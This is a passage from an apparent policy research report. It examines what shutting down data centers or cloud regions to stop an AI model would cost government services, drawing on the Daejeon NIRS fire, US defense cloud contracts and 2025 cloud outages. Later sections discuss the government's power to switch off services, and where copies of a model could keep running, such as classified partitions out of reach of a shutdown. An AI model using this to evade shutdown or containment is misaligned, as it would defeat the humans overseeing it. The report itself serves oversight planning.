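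The auditors used the corrected count and got a similar result, finding disaster recovery systems for 54 of the 709, or 7.6 percent. NIRS used only seven of these to restore a service, possibly because many were too limited to be useful. Lee Yongseok, who runs the interior ministry's digital government office, said that some existed only on a minimal scale or only as data backups, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Disaster Recovery System Hindered by Budget Constraints... Gongju Center Opening Still Delayed*.

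This was very different from what the government had said, which was that NIRS spread its work over centers in Daejeon, Gwangju and Gongju and could switch quickly between them if one failed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored*. Having several centers doesn't help much if each runs different systems. The Gwangju center could have taken over a Daejeon service only if it had the software, recent data and enough spare machines.

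The burned room was also harder to recover because it housed part of the ministries' shared G-Cloud. Recovery there required standby servers and a second copy of the cloud environment, which NIRS had not finished building, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Redundancy Not Implemented in Cloud Environment*. Sharing machines had saved ministries from buying their own, but it also meant that a ministry could not just move its server to another building.

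#### The request that NIRS refused

In March 2024, before the fire, at least one agency asked NIRS for a disaster recovery system for a Grade 1 service. NIRS replied the next month that it could not build one until the government decided on a policy for all Grade 1 systems.

The refusal was part of a general pause. In 2024 the government told agencies not to invest in disaster recovery for systems in Grades 1 and 2 until research and pilot projects had identified the best model, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[Reporter’s Notebook] Government Measures That Missed the Mark*. A common design would probably be cheaper than dozens of separate ones, but the pause applied to the systems that most needed protection, and the government had no temporary measure to cover them.

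The agency made its request 18 months before the fire. NIRS might not have finished a full second system by then, but it would have had time to arrange frequent backups to a distant site. Lee Yongseok said instead that the systems were not duplicated because the ministry could not afford it. Both explanations may be true, since waiting for a better model also postpones the cost. The ministry now plans recovery arrangements for 97 major systems by 2028 and expects to close the Daejeon center in 2030, according to ZDNet Korea.

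#### No agreed order of recovery

NIRS's 2025 accident manual did not set recovery times for systems of different importance. After the fire, staff therefore started with the most damaged rooms, according to Financial News. Of the 58 systems that most needed a quick recovery, 12 took more than three weeks, and 10 of these took more than four.

It is hard to know how much time a better plan would have saved. The other 46 systems in that group came back within three weeks, when most systems of all kinds were probably still down. The 12 slow ones may have been in the burned room, where staff needed new equipment whatever their priorities. But with clear targets, staff could have used the first new machines for those 12. The lack of targets probably slowed recovery of a few important services without adding much to the 95-day total.

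Staff at an agency with systems in Daejeon told the committee that the division of responsibilities between NIRS and the ministries was unclear. They also complained that NIRS shared too little information about the state of its systems and that they had no single contact there. These problems matter more after a fire, because a service can resume only when NIRS has repaired the machine and the ministry has checked that its software and data work.

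Money may have been less of an obstacle after the fire than before it. The cabinet approved 152.1 billion won in emergency funds on 21 October, including 130.3 billion for computer equipment. Officials had already expected new machines to speed up recovery starting on 15 October, so they had not waited for the cabinet's approval to arrange them.

The systems that moved to Daegu may have had to wait longer for funding. On 11 November the cabinet approved another 26.1 billion won, including 19.6 billion to move 15 systems from four ministries to a cloud at the Daegu center. The last of the relocated systems started running 49 days after the approval.

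### What the fire cost

Three estimates of the damage are in circulation, and they differ mainly in what they include. NIRS made the two lower ones.

| Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 59.7 billion won | Losses to the building and facilities, plus some related costs such as clearing debris, with everything valued at its market price |
| 107 billion won | The same losses, valued at the cost of replacement |
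| 351.1 billion won | Direct losses of 101.7 billion won, plus 249.4 billion for lost work data, officials' lost productivity and the public's lost time |

The Korean Association for Public Administration produced the highest estimate for the auditors. Its figure for direct losses is close to NIRS's replacement cost, so the two estimates differ mainly because NIRS left out the cost to people who used the systems. The association's total is about $260 million at the exchange rate The Korea Times used.

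The highest estimate is the most useful for decisions about backup systems, because a second site would have prevented much of the lost time even if the fire had still destroyed the building. It is also the least certain, because researchers had to put a value on things that, unlike burned servers, have no price, such as an hour someone spent waiting at a community center or a document an official could not recover.

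The government set aside 178.2 billion won in emergency funds for recovery, including wages and cloud fees. This amount overlaps with the damage in the table but is not a fourth estimate of it. The equipment money alone was more than NIRS's estimate of the entire replacement cost, so either that estimate was too low or the government bought more than it had lost.

### How a deliberate shutdown would differ

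A government that chose to switch off a data center would avoid much of what slowed the recovery in Daejeon. The servers, storage and cooling would still work afterward. Officials could pick a quiet weekend, warn the public and move their most important services beforehand. If they wanted the site off for only a day or two, they should be able to restart it far sooner than NIRS did. Restarting would still take time. In Daejeon, staff could not begin restarting any systems until more than 14 hours after cooling returned on the lower floors.

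But a government trying to stop an AI model might need to keep the site off for months, and its own services could not return to the same machines, even if they still worked. The closest comparison would then be the 16 systems that moved to Daegu and took up to 95 days to recover, rather than the ones that restarted in Daejeon. Data could also be harder to recover than it was after the fire. Officials in Daejeon could enter the building and recover data from storage that had survived, but a government that had isolated a site to contain an AI model might not want anyone to connect to its storage or carry disks out.

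Planning would also require an accurate list of what the site runs. NIRS lacked one for almost two weeks after the fire, even though it operated the Daejeon center itself. A government that rents from a cloud company may find this harder, since some of its services could depend on that company through a contractor. It would need to make the list before the cut and keep a copy elsewhere.

The scale of the damage in Daejeon can't be used to predict the damage from a cut to a commercial cloud, which would depend on how much of the cloud the cut covered. The disease agency's web forms worked because Naver and Google were unaffected, but a broad enough cut could make such forms unavailable.

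No one in Daejeon was trying to stop an AI model, so the fire provides no evidence about whether operators could turn off AI chips while leaving government servers on, or whether a model would keep running at another site. Both answers depend on how much governments and AI companies share buildings, networks and suppliers.

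## Which US defense and intelligence systems run on commercial clouds?

The companies that supply clouds to US defense and intelligence agencies are easy to identify, but it is much harder to find out what the agencies run on them. Most of the public evidence comes from contracts and disputes over them, which name few systems but show how many sites each company must have, how secret the data may be, and what the government can turn off.

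### The CIA's copy of a public cloud

In 2012 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) invited bids for Commercial Cloud Services (C2S), a cloud for the whole intelligence community that a single company would supply in full. AWS won, and IBM filed a complaint. Many of the known details come from GAO's ruling on that complaint, *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013). The CIA could order up to $600 million of services over the first four years and could extend the contract by another five.

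AWS would install a copy of its public cloud on government premises and run it there for the CIA. A fire at one of AWS's public data centers would therefore not damage the CIA's machines, but the CIA would still depend on AWS's staff and software.

IBM's evaluated price was $93.9 million, compared with $148.1 million for AWS. The CIA preferred AWS's technology, partly because its evaluators doubted that IBM's cloud would automatically add machines when an agency's own software became busy. IBM also argued that the CIA had ignored news reports of outages at AWS. The evaluators knew about them but thought the reports had too little detail to show whether AWS had broken its service commitments, and GAO accepted this.

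GAO upheld other parts of the complaint, finding that the CIA had not compared prices for one sample task on a common basis and had relaxed a rule about computer viruses only for AWS. The CIA then decided to invite new final bids, and AWS sued to stop it, according to Wheeler (2013), *Opinion and Order*. Judge Wheeler ruled for AWS on 7 October 2013, a few hours after hearing arguments, according to Nextgov's *Judge rules for Amazon Web Services over IBM in CIA cloud case* (2013).

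The solicitation gave the winner 270 days to get the cloud working. AWS opened its Top Secret region in 2014 for the 17 agencies that then made up the intelligence community. In 2017 it added a separate region for data classified as Secret, one level below Top Secret.

In November 2020 the CIA chose AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM for Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), the successor to C2S. The contract can run for up to 15 years and could be worth tens of billions of dollars. The five companies compete for orders, whereas C2S had only one supplier, AWS. But AWS had a six-year head start, and an agency that had already built systems in AWS's Top Secret region would have to pay to move them. The CIA doesn't publish how much work each company has won.

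AWS is still trying to attract intelligence customers. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reported that AWS was offering intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits. The credits make it cheaper to start using AWS but don't reduce the cost of leaving later.

### From one Pentagon supplier to four

The Pentagon also began by looking for a single supplier. Microsoft won its Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, which had a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years, in October 2019. AWS sued, and in July 2021, with the case unresolved, the Pentagon cancelled JEDI and announced a replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). It then invited AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to bid (GovCon Wire, *DOD Invites 4 Companies to Bid on Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability Contract*). All four won contracts in December 2022,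 with a combined ceiling of $9 billion (Demarest 2022, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor*).

Pentagon offices had been buying "one-off" clouds that did not connect with each other, according to the Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement*, which lists what the companies must provide. Besides giving the Pentagon a choice of suppliers, JWCC was supposed to replace these clouds with services that any part of the military could order, at classification levels from unclassified to Top Secret.

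The companies that won places on JWCC received no funds or orders with the award, as Forrester's *The DoD Announces The Winners For Its $9B JWCC Contract* pointed out. A company earns money only when a defense office places a task order. The office sends out its requirements, compares the companies' proposals and funds the one it chooses, according to Microsoft's guide for customers. This takes 45 business days on average, according to AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026). All the orders together can total at most $9 billion, and the Pentagon doesn't have to spend that much.

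In 2025 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which manages JWCC, put the total value of these orders at more than $3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon officials gearing up for JWCC Next enterprise cloud program solicitation*. DISA's total was more than $3.9 billion by the end of fiscal year 2025, on 30 September, Perez reported for the trade publication MeriTalk. By June 2026 DISA had placed 205 orders with a life-cycle value of just over $7.2 billion, Jeff Marshall, its director of hosting and computing, told MeriTalk.

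But the Pentagon had obligated (legally committed itself to pay) only about $1 billion by September 2026, according to contract data in Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). Life-cycle value probably also includes future years that customers have not yet funded and may never use.

Actual spending is probably much closer to $1 billion, or about $270 million a year since the award. But the contract data could be missing some classified orders, and the military also buys cloud services through other contracts.

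The Navy placed a central order with each of the four companies in June 2026, according to its Neptune Cloud Management Office, which manages cloud services for the Navy and Marine Corps. Individual programs can use these orders instead of arranging their own.

### JWCC's successor

DISA is replacing JWCC with the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace, which it first called JWCC Next. A May 2026 notice, reproduced by FedOps, described three planned contracts: one for the largest cloud companies, one for software and smaller infrastructure providers, and one for newer companies and small businesses. DISA has since combined the last two into a single contract called Premier, but customers will still see three tiers of services.

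Core, the contract for the largest companies, is further along. DISA published the solicitation on 8 September 2026, with bids due by 6 October, according to MeriTalk. DISA expects to award the contract between July and September 2027 and had announced no winners by early December 2026. The Premier solicitation should follow in early 2027.

Core's ceiling is $21.6 billion, more than twice JWCC's, but Core could last ten years, while the JWCC work statement allows for five, including two one-year options. The average annual ceiling would therefore rise only from $1.8 billion to about $2.2 billion.

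The move from JWCC to Core may leave little time to change suppliers. JWCC's last option ends in November 2027, two to five months after DISA expects to award Core, although Forrester gives June 2028 as JWCC's estimated completion date. John Hale, a DISA official, told DefenseScoop that the two contracts would overlap to allow a transition. A few months should be enough to sign a new order with the same company, but probably not to rebuild a large system for another one. This gives the four current suppliers an advantage, even though any large US cloud company can compete.

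DISA leaders also want a more diverse set of suppliers, according to GovCIO Media's *DISA Plans Unified Cloud Marketplace to Expand JWCC*. Buying software from more companies may not achieve this, because it may all run on the same few clouds. JWCC already offers other companies' products, but only those that can run on one of the four suppliers' infrastructure. Premier could do more to diversify suppliers by including smaller companies that operate their own infrastructure.

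### The missions that public sources name

Alee Long, who manages JWCC at DISA, told an AFCEA conference that most of the work on JWCC is at Impact Levels 5 and 6. The Pentagon uses these levels to set security requirements for clouds. Level 5 is for the most sensitive unclassified data, and Level 6 is for Secret data. Long's position makes this good evidence that the military uses JWCC for much more than public websites, but Long did not name the systems.

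In June 2026, the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces with fuel, food and spare parts, asked for bids to host its enterprise resource planning system in a cloud for up to seven years, at a cost of up to $903 million, according to Edwards (2026), in *DLA Seeks Offers for $903M ERP Cloud Hosting Support IDIQ*. Organizations use such software to manage orders, stock and payments. The request describes a plan and does not establish where the system runs today. If the system stopped, weapons would still work, but units might soon have trouble getting parts for them.

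Other public statements are less specific. According to the Department of Defense, when it announced the JWCC awards, its chief information officer, John Sherman, mentioned Joint All Domain Command and Control. This is an effort to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the armed services. He was describing an intended use, so his statement does not establish that command systems now run on JWCC.

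The CIA's C2S solicitation gives a clue to what the intelligence agencies run on commercial clouds. Bidders had to price six sample tasks, including analyzing 100-terabyte batches of raw data year-round on clusters of thousands of machines. The task was hypothetical, but the CIA presumably chose it because it resembled real work.

Some military cloud computing takes place far from any large data center. The JWCC work statement requires each company to offer a device that people can carry and a portable data center that can be set up on an aircraft carrier or at an airfield. This equipment must keep working without a connection, except for functions that need one. Earlier Navy orders with Google and Oracle included air-gapped field equipment, according to GovCon Wire's *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability UCM Core IDIQ*. Units with such equipment could keep using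 some of their software if their connection were cut, though their data would gradually go out of date.

DISA still runs 10 data centers of its own in the United States and overseas, along with a private cloud called Stratus, Perez reported. If a cut stopped every commercial cloud, these would keep running unless they depended on one of those clouds.

### What is secret

The Pentagon has released the JWCC work statement, which leaves the companies' work locations blank. Within 18 months of the award, each company had to have at least three data centers serving each classification level. Two of these must be in the United States, at least 400 miles apart and on separate power grids. A single fire or local blackout should therefore not stop everything a company runs for the Pentagon at any one level.

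The work statement lets companies put classified and unclassified data centers at the same location, as long as the classified one meets the security rules. It also lets the Pentagon and other agencies share a secure facility if they sign an agreement. A power cut at one location could therefore affect public, military and intelligence systems together. Whether any location has all three is secret.

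The public also doesn't know what share of military work runs on commercial clouds, but the Pentagon should have much of the information needed to work it out. Each company must report monthly how much network traffic, processing and storage the Pentagon uses, and how this compares with the company's total. The traffic and processing figures are broken down by availability zone. NIRS lost its inventory in the Daejeon fire, but after a similar fire DISA would at least know how much computing it had lost, if the monthly reports were good.

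It might not know which missions had stopped. A simulation that can wait a month could be using a thousand times as many processor cores as the system that checks the identity of everyone who logs in.

The number of missions that could switch to a second site is also secret. The companies must provide tools for automatic switching, but customers have to configure them.

Long said that DISA had taken part in tabletop exercises with the military's cyber defense command to improve the resilience of its clouds. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an emergency without switching anything off. They can discover that nobody knows whom to call, but they can't confirm that a program will restart in another data center.

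Air-gapped regions still depend on their supplier's other sites for new software. JWCC companies must have a secure way to send updates from lower classification levels to higher ones. If an outage stopped the sites where a company prepares its updates, its Top Secret region could probably keep running but would begin to miss security fixes.

The same channel could also carry a fault into the region. Google's global outage in June 2025 happened because a bad policy change reached every region within seconds. An air gap makes such a rapid spread less likely, but an update could still contain a mistake that nobody noticed in testing.

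### Do four suppliers reduce dependence?

The Pentagon now has four companies under contract. AWS accounted for 55 percent of the money obligated by September 2026 and Microsoft for 28 percent, according to Washington Technology. Google and Oracle shared the other 17 percent.

A common measure of such concentration is 1 divided by the sum of the companies' squared shares. It is 4 for four equal suppliers and 1 for a single supplier. For JWCC it is about 2.5, so the money is about as concentrated as it would be with two or three equal suppliers. This is only a rough guide to dependence because an expensive system is not always important.

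All four companies on the military's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) contract are also on the intelligence agencies' Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E) contract, so the agencies add little diversity of suppliers. If AWS went out of business or lost its control plane, the military and the intelligence agencies could lose services at once. Separate regions protect them from many technical faults, but not from every problem at the company that runs them.

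The Navy's Neptune office argues that using all four companies improves resilience because private infrastructure and dedicated connections reduce the risk of network disruptions and of depending on a single point. Dedicated connections should help when an ordinary network link fails, but not when a program's only working copy is in a cloud that has stopped.

The central orders may help more by saving time. An office with no order at a second company would wait an average of 45 business days for a new one. A Navy program can use an existing order, so it could start moving much sooner. The orders also give Neptune a reason to concentrate its work, because it expects to save money through discounts on larger contracts.

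#### Why an order is not enough

Even with an order at Google, an agency has to adapt a program built for AWS before it can run there. Suppose a Navy maintenance program keeps its records in DynamoDB, the AWS database that failed in October 2025. The Navy can copy the records to Google, but the program will still send its requests in DynamoDB's format. Engineers have to change the code that sends those requests, set up permissions again and test everything. They may also need a new security authorization before the program can handle military data there.

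The JWCC work statement helps customers move their data more than it helps them move their software. A company must produce a portability plan, with instructions for extracting a customer's data, settings and activity logs, only if a task order requires one. The contract does not cover migration services, so a customer that wants to leave needs its own engineers or a separate contract.

The Pentagon also requires commercial parity, meaning that each company should offer the same services at every classification level as it sells to the public. The same commands should also work the same way, except where security rules prevent it. Developers can therefore write a program in an unclassified AWS region and reuse it in the Top Secret one. This saves work but also encourages them to use services that only AWS offers, which may make customers more dependent on the company they choose first.

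The Pentagon requires all four cloud companies to support its tool for creating accounts and tracking costs, so those tasks work the same way on each cloud. But the tool doesn't translate one company's database commands into another's. It also adds a layer that all four clouds share, although programs that are already running shouldn't need it from minute to minute.

DISA seems to emphasize portability more in the next contract. One of the seven main tasks in Core is to let customers move data and applications in standardized formats, according to GovCon Wire. Standard formats would make the maintenance records easier to move, though engineers would still have to adapt the program that uses them.

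Having four suppliers gives the Pentagon more choice for new systems and a better position in price negotiations. It also limits the share of systems that stop when one company fails. The protection for any one mission depends on whether its program already runs in a second cloud and, if not, how quickly engineers can move it there. A program that would take six months to move has some protection against a supplier's gradual decline, but almost none against a sudden cutoff.

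### What the Pentagon can switch off itself

The JWCC work statement requires that the Pentagon be able to turn off any of its cloud services, either for all users or for a chosen group. The Pentagon can also set a spending limit that suspends services when a customer reaches it. The cloud provider may not delete the stored data and must be able to restore a suspended service to its previous state. These powers would let the Pentagon stop one of its own programs, including an AI service, while leaving others on.

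The Pentagon can also order urgent changes to the infrastructure. When it reports a critical security weakness or a national security need, the company has eight hours to start making the requested changes. The rule covers hardware and software used for JWCC. It doesn't give the Pentagon a general right to switch off a company's commercial customers, so a government would need other legal powers to stop an AI model elsewhere in the company's cloud.

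Cutting off a whole data center could interfere with these narrower controls. The work statement requires each company to keep unrestricted physical access to its JWCC infrastructure and be able to carry out orders within eight hours. If officials sealed off a building to contain an AI model, company staff might be unable to maintain the military systems there. If they cut the network instead, the Pentagon could lose the remote controls it would use to turn off services one at a time.

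## Do government systems share sites and suppliers with AI models?

Officials who seal off a building to contain an AI model will disrupt government work only if government systems share resources with the model. How much they share depends mainly on the kind of site. In a public cloud region, a tax portal and a chatbot can share a building, power, network, control plane, staff and supplier. A government cloud region separates agencies' systems from most of these shared resources, but agencies now run AI models there too. Some of the large campuses that companies build to train AI models may hold no government systems.

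### What each kind of site shares

In the table below, "public AI" means a model that a company offers to its ordinary customers. "Internal AI" means a model that runs in the same government region, air-gapped region or state-run center as an agency's other systems. The entries for government and air-gapped regions mostly describe AWS, and other companies' regions may differ. "Undisclosed" means that the answer is not clear from the operators' public descriptions.

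| Layer | Public region | Government region | Air-gapped region | State-run center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Possibly; undisclosed | Public AI: probably not. Internal AI: undisclosed | Public AI: probably not, though the sites may be neighbors. Internal AI: undisclosed | Only if the state runs AI there |
| Power and cooling | Possibly, within one zone; undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Only if the state runs AI there |
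| Network | Yes | Public AI: only the public internet. Internal AI: yes | Public AI: no. Internal AI: probably | Possibly, through links to the outside; undisclosed |
| Control plane | Yes | Public AI: a few functions, such as billing. Internal AI: yes | Public AI: no direct connection. Internal AI: probably | Only if the state runs AI there |
| Operating staff | Probably | Public AI: undisclosed. Internal AI: probably | Public AI: undisclosed. Internal AI: probably | Possibly, through contractors; undisclosed |
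| Supplier | Yes, if the AI uses the same cloud | Yes, if the AI uses the same cloud | Yes, if the AI uses the same cloud | Possibly, as landlord or equipment maker |

Information about the physical layers has the most gaps. A ministry that rents servers in a public cloud region picks the region and perhaps the zone, but the cloud company picks the building and rack, so the ministry can't tell whether an AI company's servers are in the next room. If both sets of servers are in the same zone, they could lose power together. Being in different zones protects them only partly, since the power failure at Google's London region in October 2026 also caused errors in neighboring zones.

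A government knows whether it has put AI in its own data centers, but even state-run centers depend on companies. KT, NIRS's landlord in Daejeon, belongs to the same corporate group as KT Cloud, so that group housed some of the state's own servers and also owned many of the servers the state rented.

### How companies separate government regions

AWS tells its public-sector customers that it sorts its regions into partitions, groups of regions with separate data, networks and machines. GovCloud is one partition, and the standard public regions belong to another. According to AWS's comparison of the two, only vetted US citizens may administer GovCloud, under access controls separate from those in other regions.

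AWS calls its GovCloud regions "physically isolated" from all its other regions but doesn't give their addresses. That isolation should keep a GovCloud server out of the rack that holds a public chatbot. But the data centers that house them could still draw power from the same substation, so a government that cut grid power to one might also cut it to the other.

Some connections also remain at the control plane. Route 53 accepts changes only in a public region, and billing runs through the public partition. AWS pairs every GovCloud account with a standard account there, which receives the bills and is the only place an agency can see its usage reports. If AWS froze an agency's standard account because someone had misused an AI model through it, programs in GovCloud would probably keep running for a while, since they don't depend on that account. But an agency would be wise to ask AWS in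 advance what happens to a GovCloud account whose paired account is closed.

Customers can undo part of the separation. Programs in the two partitions can't communicate directly, but AWS publishes advice on connecting them for agencies that need both. If a permit system in GovCloud looks up addresses in a database in a public region, it may stop issuing permits when that region fails, even though GovCloud is still working. AWS's list of its own dependencies would not include this one, because the agency created it.

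The air-gapped regions have fewer such connections. AWS staffs its Top Secret cloud around the clock with US citizens who have security clearances. AWS doesn't say whether they also look after other regions. If they do, an emergency in the public cloud could leave fewer of them available for classified systems.

#### Two separate keys that failed on the same day

Microsoft reserves part of its Azure cloud, called Azure Government, for US agencies and their contractors. A fault on 8 December 2025 is a good test of how much this separation achieves. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, attempts to manage services failed in all Azure Government regions from 11:04 to 14:13 Eastern time.

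The fault was in Azure Resource Manager, the program that receives administrators' requests and checks whether they have permission. It uses a key to read the permissions from a database. An internal Microsoft system regularly replaces such keys. Staff were supposed to replace this one by hand, after switching the program to another key, but they had left automatic replacement on by mistake. When the system replaced the key, Resource Manager could no longer read the permissions. Every Azure Government region relied on copies of the same permissions, so having several regions did not help.

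Microsoft's separate cloud in China had failed in the same way earlier that day. Each cloud had its own key and timer, but Microsoft had created both keys on the same day in February 2025 with the same wrong setting. The timers ran out about three hours apart, and the second key changed before engineers had fully repaired the damage from the first.

Nothing spread from China to the United States, so the separation worked as designed. The second outage still happened because the same company had made the same mistake in both places. This kind of sharing is hard to see in a diagram of networks and buildings. It also matters less in a deliberate cut than in an accident, because cutting one cloud doesn't automatically cut the other.

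Most running programs seem to have kept working, since Microsoft describes the failure as a problem with management operations. But it affected Azure Backup and Azure Site Recovery, which customers use to restore data and to restart programs in another region. An agency that had lost a data center that morning might have been unable to use the tools it had bought to recover.

Faults in the public regions don't necessarily reach the government ones. On 30 September 2026, a surge of software updates overloaded the system that manages Azure's network gateways, causing nearly six hours of intermittent failures. Microsoft's *Azure status history* lists 33 affected regions, from Chile to South Korea, none of them in Azure Government.

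### AI models inside government regions

Separation from public AI matters less if an agency runs AI alongside its other systems. AWS, which sells GovCloud, says agencies increasingly use large language models there. In its published setup guide, the model runs on EC2, AWS's ordinary service for renting servers. An agency that follows the guide manages the model and its other programs through the same control plane, even if the machines are in different buildings.

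Azure Government has AI models too. In December 2025, administrators had trouble managing services there, including Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft's customers use OpenAI's models. That month, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial AI models for unclassified work, starting with Google's Gemini.

Amazon has the largest known plan. On 24 November 2025, it announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the US government (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Amazon says it will add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions, which is more power than a typical large nuclear reactor produces. Construction was due to begin in 2026. Agencies could use Anthropic's Claude, Amazon's own Nova models and models with downloadable weights, and could also train or adapt their own models.

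Amazon promised "expanded access" to these services, so agencies probably had some of them already, but it didn't list which models ran at which classification level. Its plan to spend up to $50 billion also doesn't show how much it has built. Building even a fraction of what it planned would mean that the classified regions host AI.

It is less clear whether the new AI servers will be in the same buildings as older government systems. Amazon describes purpose-built infrastructure and new data centers, which suggests separate buildings. SiliconANGLE describes the plan as both construction and expansion, so some equipment may go into existing sites. Separate buildings would make it easier to turn off the AI while keeping a payroll or logistics system running. But the AI and the older systems would still be in the same region, and they would probably share administrators and software for managing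 permissions.

A company may also run copies of one model in several partitions. If a government wanted to stop Claude entirely, shutting down AWS's public regions would leave any copies in the Secret and Top Secret regions running. Officials who feared only misuse by outsiders might leave those copies on, since they would be out of reach of the public internet. If officials feared the model itself, they would have to shut down computing that defense and intelligence agencies use.

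#### An AI service that failed by itself

AI and other services in the same region don't always stop together. On 29 September 2026, requests to Azure OpenAI in Microsoft's Sweden Central region failed intermittently for almost six hours. Microsoft traced the problem to a service that looks up each customer's account details before a model answers.

A routine software change had emptied the temporary stores that normally answer most lookups. This happened at the busiest time of day, and traffic to the lookup service rose to about 20 times the usual level. The service ran out of network connections. An automatic health check then wrongly marked its machines as broken and kept restarting them, which left fewer to handle lookups. The service began to recover when engineers changed the health check.

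Microsoft lists only AI services as affected, so ordinary servers in Sweden Central probably kept working. This means the AI service has its own layer that can fail separately, and an operator could presumably block that layer without shutting down the other systems there. But the layer controls requests from customers, so blocking it would keep people from using the models without necessarily stopping a training run or an AI system that already had access to servers in the region.

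### What stopped in the October 2025 outages

Suppliers' documents describe the connections that engineers know about, but outages can reveal others that nobody had noticed or thought important. Two outages within ten days in October 2025, one at AWS and one at Microsoft, each stopped government services in countries far from the fault.

#### Northern Virginia, 20 October

The AWS outage started at 7:48 in the morning British time and lasted about fourteen and a half hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Most of that time came after DynamoDB, the database that failed first, was working again. The software that manages AWS's physical servers depends on DynamoDB to confirm the state of each server every few minutes. When the database came back, so many servers needed confirming that attempts timed out and the work piled up. Engineers had no established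 procedure for this, so they limited new requests and restarted parts of the system by hand.

In Britain, people trying to log in to the Government Gateway to file a tax return got an error message from about 9:30 in the morning, according to Scott's *What does the AWS outage mean for Making Tax Digital?* (2025). *HMRC impacted by Amazon internet problems* (2025) reported that employers also had trouble sending payroll returns to HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC). In Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services* (2025), the minister Ian Murray said the Home Office, the Department for Work and Pensions and the DVLA, which licenses drivers and vehicles, had problems too, but he didn't describe them. Nine days after the outage, the government did not yet know what it had cost. AWS's services were back by Monday evening, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Digital Service* (2025), but there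 is no public record of how long each department's services were down.

HMRC later said that it had designed "the majority of" its core systems to keep running through a supplier's outage, PublicTechnology reported. But taxpayers reach many of HMRC's online services through the Government Gateway. If they can't log in, they can't use those services, even if the tax databases behind them are still working.

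The US government had services in the affected region too. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2025) processes data from its weather and environmental satellites there. Its first alarms came nine minutes after the outage began, and the failure delayed virtually all of its satellite products. NOAA first expected the problem to last about five or six hours, but it was still working through delayed data more than 15 hours after the first alarm, though it believed it had lost none. NOAA's experience shows that some government work runs outside the dedicated government regions, and an agency with unclassified data may have good reasons to choose a public region over GovCloud.

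Users also lost access to ChatGPT and to Perplexity, an AI search service, at about the time the outage began, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). This is direct evidence that government services and AI services depended on the same region, but it doesn't establish that the models ran there. A chatbot becomes unavailable if its login page or its stored conversations are in a failed region, even if the chips that run the model are elsewhere.

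AWS had not expected some of the dependencies. Redshift, its service for analyzing large databases, had a defect that made it look up certain users' groups in Northern Virginia, wherever the database was. Those users could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half. AWS's customer support website switched to its backup in another region as planned, but another program then supplied it with invalid account data, and the website locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

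#### Microsoft's front door, 29 October

Nine days later, Microsoft's Azure Front Door failed. It receives visitors' requests at more than 210 locations around the world and passes them to the right website or program. Thousands of customers share each location, and Microsoft uses Front Door for many of its own services. A ministry can therefore have its servers in its own country and still depend on Front Door to connect them to the public.

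*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) gives Microsoft's account of the failure. Two versions of the management software processed a sequence of changes to customers' settings, which produced data that the servers could not handle. Microsoft releases such changes in stages and checks the servers' health at each stage. The servers passed every check because the faulty data did not crash them until a later cleanup step, after it had spread everywhere. By then, Microsoft's automatic backup of the "last known good" settings also contained the faulty data. Each crashed location had to reload hundreds of thousands of settings, which took about four and a half hours.

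The whole disruption lasted eight hours and 20 minutes, from 15:45 to 00:05 UTC, according to Magna5's *Microsoft 365 Outage* (2025). The affected services included an AI assistant for security staff and parts of Entra ID, Microsoft's system for managing logins.

The Scottish Parliament was voting on more than 400 amendments to a land reform bill when its electronic voting system stopped working. Claridge (2025) reported in *Scottish Parliament’s voting suspended after Microsoft outage* that the presiding officer suspended the votes at 4:30 p.m., after half an hour, and later sent everyone home. The members were all in the same room and could have voted by roll call, but calling every name for hundreds of amendments would have taken a very long time. Business resumed the next day.

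In New Zealand, where it was already Thursday morning, 30 October, Fire and Emergency, Health NZ and Immigration NZ all reported problems, according to RNZ's *Global Microsoft outage highlights problems with lack of companies* (2025). The fire service could still take and respond to emergency calls. Health NZ said hospitals were working normally but some community systems, including one for pharmacy vaccinations, had trouble. The Hibiscus Coast App, a local news service, reported that the parliament and police websites were also down.

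In both countries the most urgent services kept running, which suggests that they had their own systems or a manual alternative. A longer outage could have done more harm, because pharmacies can postpone vaccinations for a morning much more easily than for a month.

Front Door had already failed earlier that month, on 9 October, when an engineer's manual cleanup bypassed the staged checks. The failure mainly affected service in Europe and Africa. Microsoft has since changed the design so that a server keeps its old settings if new ones crash the management process. It also planned to isolate customers from each other by June 2026. If that work succeeded, the same fault today would probably affect far fewer governments.

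#### Did the government regions fail?

Neither company's account of the October outages mentions its US government regions. For AWS, this probably means GovCloud was unaffected, since it is separate from the public region where the fault occurred.

Microsoft's case is harder to judge. At one point its status page showed network problems in all of its regions worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Says It’s Recovering From Global Cloud Outage* (2025), but that page may have covered only the public regions. Tiwari and colleagues don't say whether agencies in Azure Government used the same Front Door locations as other customers. If they did, the agencies' servers could have been running normally but unreachable through Front Door.

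### When another state controls the servers

The October outages also affected governments that had no authority over the equipment that failed. A foreign state can cut the power and network connections of a data center on its territory, whoever owns it. It can also give orders to companies headquartered there, which may be able to carry them out in data centers abroad.

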